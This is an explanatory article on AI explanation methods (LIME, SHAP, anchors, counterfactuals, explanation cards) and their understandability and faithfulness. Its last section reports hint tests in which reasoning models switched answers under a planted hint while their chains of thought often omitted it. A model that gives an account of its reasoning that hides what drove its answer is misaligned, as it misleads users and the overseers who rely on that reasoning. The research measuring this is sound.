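# Transparency of AI Explanations: Can the People Who Rely on Them Understand, Check and Challenge Them?

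## What AI explanations are and who relies on them

An AI explanation is anything a person receives to show why an AI system produced a particular output. A bank may tell an applicant which figure in her application counted against her. A diagnostic program may highlight the symptoms behind its prediction of flu, and a chatbot may print a page of reasoning above its answer. An explanation is transparent to the extent that the people who receive it can understand it, find out whether it is true, and use it to check the output or hold someone responsible for that output. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, one of the OECD's AI principles, similarly calls for plain information that lets people understand and challenge outputs that affect them.

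A person may make important plans based on one sentence of explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her account and applies for a loan. The bank's model, which uses age, income and account balance, rejects her. The bank explains that her balance is too low and suggests that she raise it to $14,000 before reapplying. The model would have approved her with that balance if her age and income were the same. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. But by then she will be older and earning more, and the explanation applied only to a 32-year-old earning $50,000. The model may still approve her, but she cannot tell from the bank's explanation. Günther and colleagues therefore want banks to add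 an "explanation card" that states which conclusions are safe to draw.

### Open models and transparent explanations

A model is transparent when people can inspect how it works. A transparent model can exist without transparent explanations, and vice versa.

When a large language model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) are published, anyone can inspect them and still have no idea why the model gave one answer rather than another. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance in language models, classes such models as transparent because their developers disclose the architecture and parameters, but notes that models of this size are not inherently interpretable. Simpler models can have the same problem. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that even a weighted sum becomes incomprehensible once hundreds or thousands of inputs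 contribute to it, although anyone can inspect each weight. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) repeats the scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's more general complaint that the ideal of transparency confuses seeing with knowing. The OECD principle does not generally require the release of source code, partly because code may be too technical to help people understand an outcome and partly because it may be a trade secret.

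The bank in the loan example, by contrast, can keep its model secret and still give the applicant a true and readable sentence about her balance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued for such explanations while lawyers were debating whether European data protection law contained a right to explanation at all. They thought an explanation should help a person act. The applicant may want to understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and she doesn't need to know the model's internal logic for any of these.

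According to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, while a complex model needs a simpler stand-in. This stand-in is a post-hoc explanation, which software computes after the fact for a model that people cannot read. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) argues that only a complete description of the model would be entirely true to it, and nobody could take that in, so making an explanation more readable means losing some detail. Which details can be left out depends on what the reader wants to know. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a single framework for describing explanation methods, therefore argues that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically meets the recipient's need.

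This field has no settled vocabulary. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* uses "interpretability" for questions about how a model works and "transparency" for questions about the people and institutions that design, test and govern it.

### Methods for explaining a score

LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) comes from the 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. It fits a simple model in the neighbourhood of a single case. Suppose a classifier has labelled a newsgroup post "atheism" rather than "Christianity". LIME makes many altered copies of the post by leaving out words at random, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies that stay close to the original. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with a cap on how many words may appear in it. Formally, it looks for the simple model $g$ that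 minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where the first term measures how badly $g$ matches the real model $f$ near the case $x$ (with $\pi_x$ as the measure of nearness) and the second penalises complexity. The output is a short list of words, each with a number. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that was right on 94% of posts it had not seen in training. The list included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy figure alone would have given no hint of this.

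SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the method of Lundberg and Lee, also assigns a number to each input. Methods that do this are called feature attribution methods. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In an invented example, a model scores loan applications on income and savings. When an input is unknown, SHAP averages the model's output over the values that input might have. With neither input known, the score is 0.3, the average over all applicants. With income alone it is 0.5, with savings alone 0.4, and with both 0.9. Income's contribution depends on which input is added first, so SHAP averages it over both orders.

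| Order | Income adds | Savings adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Savings first | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| Mean (SHAP value) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The values add up from the baseline to the score: 0.3 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.9. For a set $F$ of any number of inputs, the value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

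where $v(S)$ is the average score when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$; with two inputs it is always one half. The number of subsets doubles with every added input, so in practice software usually estimates the sum from samples.

Lundberg and Lee proved that no other attribution of this additive form meets three conditions together. The numbers must add up to the output. An absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number must not fall. This is an argument for SHAP over its rivals, but it does not make the numbers easy to interpret. In the example, income adds 0.2 on its own and 0.5 when savings are present, but SHAP gives only the average, 0.35. A different model that scored 0.65 with income alone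 and 0.55 with savings alone would produce the same pair of SHAP values, so a reader who has only those values cannot tell the two models apart. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative when it rules out model behaviour that the output alone does not.

An anchor explains a prediction with an if-then rule instead of numerical weights. When the rule's conditions hold, the model almost always makes the same prediction, whatever the values of the other inputs. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) sets "almost always" at 95%. For a model trained on data from the lending website Lending Club, one rule was that a FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or less leads to the prediction "bad loan". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the contrast as one between a local linear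 model and a local rule. An advantage of the rule is that readers can see where it applies. LIME may give the word "not" a positive weight in a review that calls a film "not bad", and a reader could wrongly assume that "not" is positive in other reviews too. The anchor requires both "not" and "bad", so it does not suggest that "not" is positive by itself. However, an anchor is of limited help to a borrower who wants to change a "bad loan" prediction. For scores between 649 and 699, the rule for "good loan" also depended on the size of the loan, so a better credit score alone did not guarantee that prediction.

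A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. The advice to the 32-year-old about her balance is also a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues concede that there are usually several counterfactuals for a decision, and the bank might have been able to name an income instead of a balance. Ideally the counterfactual changes as little as possible, but they also concede that the smallest change is not always the most useful, since some things about a person are hard or impossible to change. Practical search programs also use shortcuts, which, as Günther and colleagues note in their paper on informativeness, are not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

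### Explanations that language models write

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. A self-explanation is the model's account of why it answered as it did, for instance in reply to a user who asks. Only the chain of thought can influence the answer, because the self-explanation comes afterwards. Neither has to satisfy an equation like the one behind SHAP. The model generates both in the same way as any other text, and even a fluent account may not match the computation behind the answer.

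Users of commercial models often do not see the chain of thought. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its developer documentation that the visible reasoning is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes the same practice for the older o3 and o4-mini models and gives safety as the reason. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download, are an exception. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass on the raw text, which OpenAI's hosted models did not offer. A summary may differ from the chain of thought, which may itself differ from whatever determined the answer.

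### Four audiences

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (XAI stands for explainable AI), group the people who need explanations by what they know and what they are trying to do. Their operators, subjects, validators and developers correspond to the users, affected persons, auditors and developers below. The questions apply their scheme to the loan.

| Audience | In the loan case | Knowledge of the subject | Technical knowledge | Question |
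|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Loan officer | High | Low | Should I act on this score? |
| Affected person | Applicant | Low | Low | Why did the bank refuse me, and can I do anything about it? |
| Auditor | Compliance officer | Medium | Medium | Does the model treat applicants fairly and lawfully? |
| Developer | Bank's engineers | Low | High | Where does the model go wrong, and how do we fix it? |

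One person can hold several of these roles, as Dhar and colleagues say. An engineer who audits her own model, for example, is both developer and auditor. They consider LIME and SHAP best suited to developers and auditors, and counterfactuals to everyone except developers. The loan case supports this view, at least for the applicant. A SHAP value of 0.25 for savings does not tell her how much to save, but the counterfactual figure of $14,000 does. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats thousands of people learns very little from that figure. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) predicts that these needs will conflict, because regulators and auditors need a formality that gets in the way of the simplicity end-users want. In medicine, too, needs differ. According to *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), clinicians typically need to inspect how each feature contributed to a prediction,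 while patients need an account that is accessible and does not alarm them.

There is some evidence that current transparency practices serve builders and policymakers better than end-users. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build it or build products on it, and 56 policymakers and policy experts. Among builders, 53% thought that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 28% of end-users. End-users were more likely than the others to care most about whether an output is accurate, and builders were more likely than end-users to care about how the system works. Developers publish "system cards" that document a model's testing and risks; 73% of builders knew of them or had used them, against 29% of end-users. The respondents came from an online panel and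 the researchers' own contacts, so the exact percentages do not carry over to the general public, but the gap between builders and end-users is wide. End-users' preferences also varied with the task. A statement of what the system should not be used for was among the three most useful features for 12% of end-users in a low-stakes scenario and 44% in a health scenario.

### Four properties that come apart

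An explanation is understandable to the degree that its intended audience draws correct conclusions from it. It is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output. A printout of every parameter in the bank's model would be completely faithful but wouldn't help the applicant understand the decision. Mittelstadt makes the same point about complete explanations, which may suit an engineer looking for a fault but be useless to someone who wants to know what in her financial history led to the refusal. Conversely, suppose the model refused the applicant because of her age, but the language model that drafts the bank's letters cited a low balance because that is the usual reason. The letter would be easy for her to follow and plausible, meaning convincing to its reader, but false.

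An explanation is verifiable to the degree that it lets a reader tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. An explanation can be faithful to the model without being verifiable. The sentence about $14,000 is true of the bank's model, but the loan officer cannot learn from it whether this woman would have repaid. A language model's solution to an equation, on the other hand, can be verifiable without being faithful. If the solution ends by putting the value of $x$ back into the equation, the reader can confirm that it fits, even if the model arrived at the value by a route it did not write down.

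The last property is usefulness for accountability, a relation in which someone must answer for a decision to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Clear and true explanations can still lack this property. Mittelstadt gives the example of a law school whose admissions model depends on ethnicity, entrance exam results and grades. An explanation could truthfully cite any one of these factors. If the school always cites the exam results, each rejected applicant gets an accurate reason she can understand, but the explanations don't reveal the dependence on ethnicity, which a court would want to know about. A technical log of the model's inputs and outputs might let an auditor prove the discrimination, though few applicants could read it.

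## Understandability: what a reader can correctly conclude

The applicant who plans to reapply at 34 probably feels that she understands the bank's letter, although the model may refuse her again. Asking readers whether an explanation is clear is therefore a poor way to measure understandability. It is better to give them a task, such as predicting the model's output for a new case, saying what a number on a chart stands for, or finding a fault in the model, and count the correct answers.

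*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the aim as a match between a person's mental model of how a system will behave and how it actually behaves. An explanation can seem clear without producing that match. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates whether an explanation appears coherent and understandable from whether it helps people reach a goal, such as making more accurate decisions.

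### What people expect of an explanation

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, even though experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. The survey has four main findings. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They expect to hear one or two causes, rarely all of them. They find causes more satisfying than statistics, so "applicants like you often default" is a weak answer without a reason. They also treat an explanation as part of a conversation, in which the speaker takes account of what the listener already believes.

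Counterfactual explanations suit people's habit of asking why one thing happened rather than another. When the applicant asks why the bank refused her, she wants to know why it didn't approve her instead. *Explainable AI* (2017) calls this habit perhaps the most important result from the social sciences, and notes that it makes the explainer's job easier. The explainer needs to know only what separates the two cases, not everything that led to the refusal. But the bank has to guess which comparison the applicant has in mind. If her brother got a loan with the same balance, she may want to know why the bank approved him and not her, and the $14,000 figure doesn't explain that.

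The conversational habit can mislead her. A loan officer who knew she needed two years to save the money would tell her if the delay could make the advice wrong. A program that searches for a similar approved applicant has no information about her plans. If the letter doesn't mention age, she may well conclude that age doesn't matter.

In a conversation she could also ask a follow-up question. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper against post-hoc explanation, cites the researcher Hoffman's analysis of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most gave shallow explanations. Systems that users could interact with and adapt were the most helpful for understanding, but they were also the rarest.

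Miller's survey describes what people look for in an explanation, but in several experiments, people who were given such explanations often didn't draw correct conclusions from them.

### Experiments on misreading

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which is a weighted sum of features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Participants used a model with either two features or eight. Some saw the model itself, weights included, which is the fullest explanation possible, while others saw only the predicted price. The two models made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in how people behaved came from the presentation.

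In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw two weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw all eight weights had a true and complete account of the model, but they did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the $350,000 corrected the price less than those who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the layout, and the difference essentially disappeared among those participants.

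These participants were laypeople recruited online. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP charts, and the other six used charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), which computes a separate effect for each input and adds the effects up. The researchers had prepared six problems for the data scientists to find. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the charts showed a spike in predicted income at that age.

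On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a find. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said about the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the group that saw the real charts, but did not rate the explanations as less reasonable. Few people in either group voiced any suspicion. Participants read GAM charts more accurately than SHAP charts, so the type of explanation mattered as well as the reader.

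In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) also studied laypeople, who played private lenders on a fictional platform. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and with the applicant's details shaded according to their SHAP values. The researchers asked 40 people in a supervised study and 107 people online how well they thought they understood the system, before and after testing that understanding. Participants rated their understanding lower after they had to use it in the test.

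People believe they know how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Warren and colleagues found the same illusion in 2023 with a system that predicted whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Chromik and colleagues suspect that SHAP encourages it, because a reader who has seen one number per input in a few cases may think she knows the rule for every case.

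These experiments show that a reader's confidence is weak evidence of understanding, among professionals as well as laypeople. Readers don't misunderstand every explanation, since seeing two weights helped people predict the model's output. Most of the experiments are more than five years old, and they tested particular charts and tables.

### Three assumptions behind the applicant's plan

A careful reader can still draw a wrong conclusion when the explanation leaves out something she needs. Günther and colleagues list three assumptions that the loan applicant is likely to make in their paper on explanation cards. To state them exactly, suppose the model gives each applicant $x$ a score $f(x)$ and approves the loan when the score is at least $t$. The loan applicant is $x_0$, and the counterfactual $x_C$ is the same woman with $14,000.

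She will assume that more is better. If $14,000 is enough, then $17,000 must be enough too, and a higher income can't hurt. This is monotonicity. For a feature $j$ such as the balance, it requires that

$$f(x_C + \lambda e_j) \ge t \quad \text{for every } \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda e_j$ means an increase of $\lambda$ in that feature alone.

She will also assume that the advice still holds if her other circumstances change slightly, for example if she gets two years older while she saves. Günther and colleagues call this property stability of the counterfactual. It requires the model to approve everyone inside a box around $x_C$ that has a lower and an upper limit for every feature.

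And she may assume that the bank would give people like her the same advice. This is stability around the input. It requires a box around $x_0$ in which every applicant $x$ satisfies

$$f(x) < t \le f\bigl(x + (x_C - x_0)\bigr).$$

The model refuses all of these applicants now but would approve them all after the same change, an extra $10,000.

Each assumption can fail while the bank's letter remains true. A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of questions, such as whether the balance is above $13,000. A random forest combines the votes of many trees. Every question cuts the space of possible applicants in two, and after thousands of cuts small patches of approval and refusal can lie side by side. In an invented example, the bank's forest makes these decisions:

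| Case | Age | Income | Balance | Decision | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant today | 32 | $50,000 | $4,000 | Refused | |
| The counterfactual in the letter | 32 | $50,000 | $14,000 | Approved | |
| She saves more than the letter asks | 32 | $50,000 | $17,000 | Refused | Monotonicity |
| She needs two years to save the money | 34 | $55,000 | $14,000 | Refused | Stability of the counterfactual |
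| A colleague with $4,500 adds $10,000 | 31 | $49,000 | $14,500 | Refused | Stability around the input |

The counterfactual nearly always has some box around it in which the decision stays the same. That box may be only a few dollars and a few weeks wide, so she needs to know its size.

Günther and colleagues produced a similar contrast with real data. They trained a single decision tree and a forest of 20 trees on the same Californian census records. Around the person they chose, all three assumptions held for the tree and failed for the forest. They concede that a bank may be unlikely to use such an erratic model, but argue that the applicant can't tell from the letter whether it does.

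### What an explanation rules out

Many different models could have produced the same letter, and the applicant doesn't know which of them the bank has. Günther and colleagues build their definition of informativeness on this. It starts from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of all the functions that the bank's model might be, given what the reader knows about it. Once she learns her own score, she can discard every function that would have given her a different one. This leaves

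$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}.$$

The explanation $\mathcal{E}$ lets her discard the functions that would have come with a different explanation:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}.$$

Now take a random sample $S$ of other applicants and write down every combination of scores that the functions in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if, with some probability above zero, the sample is one for which the explanation has ruled out at least one combination:

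$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0.$$

This requirement is easy to meet. An explanation passes even if it rules something out only for people whose circumstances are almost identical to the applicant's. But a letter that only repeats the score fails, even though it is perfectly faithful to the model. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, and an explanation that meets it may still be of no practical use.

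Gradients are the easiest case in which to see how an explanation can fail. A gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each input at one particular point, and LIME and several other methods compute variants of it. Suppose that the balance is the only input and that the bank reports a slope of $s$ at the applicant's balance $x_0$. Let $g$ be any smooth function that gives her the right score, whatever its slope is there. In a random sample nobody has exactly her balance, so there is a small gap around her with no one in it. Inside the gap, bend the function:

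$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) + \bigl(s - g'(x_0)\bigr)(x - x_0)\,b(x),$$

where $b$ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at $x_0$ and 0 outside the gap. At $x_0$ the added term is zero, so her score stays the same, but the slope there is now $s$. Outside the gap nothing has changed. The new function therefore fits the bank's explanation and gives everyone in the sample the score they had under $g$. Since $g$ could have been any smooth function with the right score for her, the gradient has ruled out no combination of scores for the others.

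Günther and colleagues prove that gradients remain uninformative even if the reader knows that the function is almost a straight line, because tiny wiggles can give it any slope at a single point. A cap on the steepness of the function doesn't help either. A gradient becomes informative if the reader also knows that the slope can change only gradually. If it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, then

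$$\bigl|f(x) - f(x_0) - s(x - x_0)\bigr| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}(x - x_0)^2.$$

Suppose the applicant's score is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a slope of 0.02 per $1,000, and that this slope changes by at most 0.001 with each further $1,000. With an extra $10,000, her score would be between 0.55 and 0.65. If the slope could change ten times as fast, her score could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. So she also needs to know $\beta$, the limit on how fast the slope can change, which isn't part of the gradient.

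The theorems of Günther and colleagues for the other methods follow the same pattern:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | Slopes are limited and change gradually, or the polynomial has limited degree and coefficients |
| Counterfactual from a search program | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has limited depth, or the score changes at a limited rate and the provider also reports the counterfactual's score |
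| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | (none of the classes above) | The guarantee is enough |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth, or a GAM built from such trees | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | A tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | (not trees of any depth) | The absence of exceptions is enough |

A counterfactual from a search program shows the applicant the model's decision at one more point. A sufficiently flexible function can pass through that point and take any values elsewhere. If the bank could guarantee that the counterfactual was the nearest one, she would also learn that the model refuses everyone closer to her than that. Practical search programs don't offer this guarantee, and even if they did, it would not help much with her plan. She would know that any smaller change would fail, but not whether the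 model would approve her at 34.

SHAP can also be defeated, even though it averages over many other inputs. Apart from the model's overall average, her SHAP values depend only on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers, such as an income identical to the cent. A deep tree can put each person in the sample into a tiny compartment containing no input that shares a value with hers, so her SHAP values place no limit on their scores. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ compartments, so it can't do this for an arbitrarily large sample. The theorem assumes that inputs vary continuously, so the argument doesn't carry over directly to real applicants, who often share an age in whole years.

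*InstaSHAP* (2025) suggests a practical way to test whether to trust SHAP by training a GAM on the same data. If the GAM is as accurate as the opaque model, a sum of separate effects probably captures most of what the inputs do, and SHAP values are generally trustworthy. If the GAM is less accurate, the user should be wary. GAMs are currently much less accurate on images and text. The test deals with inputs that affect each other, as income and savings did in the earlier SHAP example. But SHAP is still uninformative for a GAM whose separate effects can be arbitrarily jagged, so the reader also has to know that those effects are fairly simple.

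The result for anchors depends most on how strict the definition is. If a rule holds for 95% of the people who meet its conditions, any of them could be an exception. A deep tree can always place the exceptions on people in the sample, so the reader can't rule out any combination with certainty. But if she picks a person at random from those who meet the conditions, there is a 95% chance that the person gets the decision the rule states, which most people would call information. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework counts only what a reader can exclude for certain, and they leave a version based on high probability to future research. A gradient or a SHAP value comes with no such percentage, so the negative results for them are harder to dismiss.

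Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues show that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap), because a flexible function can satisfy each one by changing in an arbitrarily small area. They don't conclude that explanations are useless. An engineer looking for bugs can follow a misleading hint, find nothing and try another, whereas the applicant may spend two years following hers. The theorems concern tabular data, and they haven't extended them to text or language models.

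### Explanation cards

An explanation would be informative if it included facts about the model, which the bank can look up but the applicant can't. The bank can pass these facts on in an explanation card. Günther and colleagues demonstrate one with a decision tree trained on German credit records, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM). The tree refuses an applicant who has no savings. A search program finds a counterfactual in which the applicant has 100 DM in a savings account.

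The provider first derives a guarantee by following the tree's questions to the compartment that contains the counterfactual. Each question sets a limit, and together the limits form a box where the tree approves everyone. To guarantee stability around the input, the provider shifts this box back by the suggested change and keeps the part that overlaps with the applicant's own compartment. The tree refuses everyone in this overlap now but would approve them all after the same change.

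The provider then puts these limits into plain language. According to the card, the advice holds as long as the applicant has more than 100 DM in savings and doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference. Similar applicants who are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 DM in savings get the same decision and advice.

The card must also make clear what the guarantee does not cover. This one includes a warning that a new application could fail if the applicant's job or number of dependants changes.

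The condition about the checking account shows why a card could be worth having. Someone opening a savings account might easily open a checking account on the same visit, and they could not tell from the advice to save 100 DM that this could matter.

SHAP needs a more complicated card. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. The SHAP value for age is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the first patient were older, but this doesn't follow. Günther and colleagues show a case in which the SHAP values for age rise with age while the patient's predicted risk falls. This can happen because changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of the other inputs, which a chart for age alone doesn't show. For the card, the provider varies the age of each of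 the 50 most similar patients and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines on the chart mark the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't rely on the chart to show how age affects the prediction.

Cards create extra work for the provider, which has to analyse the model's behaviour around each case it explains. Software can fill in the wording from templates, but every combination of explanation method and use needs its own design. The loan card is an easy case because the provider can read the limits straight from a single tree. In a forest, the guarantee has to hold for the combined vote of many trees, and the resulting box may be tiny. Günther and colleagues consider a card useful even then, because it would at least show the applicant that she can't rely on the advice. A card also describes only the model it was derived from, so she needs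 a new one if the bank retrains its model before she reapplies.

It is less clear who would check the cards. They move responsibility from the reader to the provider, and Günther and colleagues argue that they could help providers meet the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. But the provider computes the guarantee and writes the card, and the applicant has no access to the model. An auditor with access could generate many test applicants within the stated limits and run the model on them. A single refusal would prove the card wrong. If the model refused none of them, the card would probably be accurate, though with a complex model the auditor could still have missed a small range of cases that the model refuses.

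Günther and colleagues haven't tested their cards on lay readers, which they leave to future work. The closest evidence they cite is a 2024 experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues, who found that laypeople understood counterfactuals more easily when these covered a range of values instead of a single point. This supports one part of the card, its use of ranges. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are a reason for caution, because the people given the most information were the worst at predicting the model's output, and a card gives the applicant much more to read than a one-sentence letter. A proper test would ask readers of the German card whether they could safely open a checking account, and compare their answers with those of people who had read only the advice to save 100 DM.

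## Faithfulness: whether the explanation is true of the model

If the model refused the applicant because of her age but the bank's letter gives her balance as the reason, the letter may be plausible enough to convince her, but it isn't faithful to the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that researchers often didn't say whether they were measuring faithfulness or plausibility, and sometimes confused the two.

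They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation looks odd, the judge at least has a reason to doubt it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the program's real reasoning.

Readers can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who rate explanations for faithfulness are really rating plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output wouldn't need an explanation. A faithful explanation can even be less plausible than an unfaithful one. LIME's word list for the atheism classifier, which included "Posting" and "Host", looked absurd because the classifier did rely on those words.

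Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve. The highlighting would help them tell right answers from wrong ones, but it would have no connection to how the model works. No real program separates right answers from wrong ones so neatly, but any correlation between nice-looking explanations and correct answers improves decisions in the same way, to a lesser degree.

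### Tests for explanations of a score

Researchers therefore test what follows from an explanation. If the explanation is itself a small model, like LIME's weighted sum, they can run it and the original model on the same cases and measure fidelity, the share of cases on which the two agree. Using fidelity to judge faithfulness assumes that two models with the same outputs reason in the same way, which is doubtful. A program that multiplies 7 by 8 through repeated addition gives the same answer as one that looks it up in a table, so a fidelity test cannot distinguish them.

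Feature attributions need a different test, called erasure. If an attribution gives the applicant's balance the largest number, deleting the balance should change the score a lot, and deleting an input with a number near zero should change it very little. Erasure assumes that inputs contribute independently, but in the earlier SHAP example they didn't. The score was 0.9 with income and savings both known, and 0.3 with neither. Deleting only income lowered the score by 0.5, and deleting only savings lowered it by 0.4. These drops add up to 0.9, although the two inputs together had raised the score by only 0.6. The SHAP values, 0.35 for income and 0.25 for savings, match neither drop, but the mismatch doesn't clearly show that the SHAP values are wrong.

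Tests like these nearly always reveal some failure. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it must misdescribe the model for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to stop collecting counterexamples and instead determine for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. Later work on language models has mostly followed this advice, at least by reporting how often explanations are faithful.

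### Hint tests

Fidelity in the sense above doesn't apply to a chain of thought, because a chain of thought isn't a small model that anyone can run. Researchers can, however, add a known influence to a question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They first ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model now answers B, the hint very probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the question changed. They then check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which it does.

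In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this method in 2023. They found that an answer suggested by a supposed expert swayed models whose chains of thought never mentioned the expert. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint swayed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so greater length does not indicate that a chain of thought is more faithful.

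Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate of acknowledging hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Among the hints, models acknowledged the professor's opinion in 53.9% of cases and a supposed earlier answer of their own in only 35.5%.

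DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the first study and 74.8% in the second, but the difference may come from how each study decided what counts as acknowledging a hint. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 switched answers.

| Classifier | All hints | Professor's opinion | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
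| 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% | 96.8% | 91.6% | 97.5% |
| The same patterns, then a vote by three language models on the remaining cases | 82.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 53.9% | 74.8% | 68.3% |

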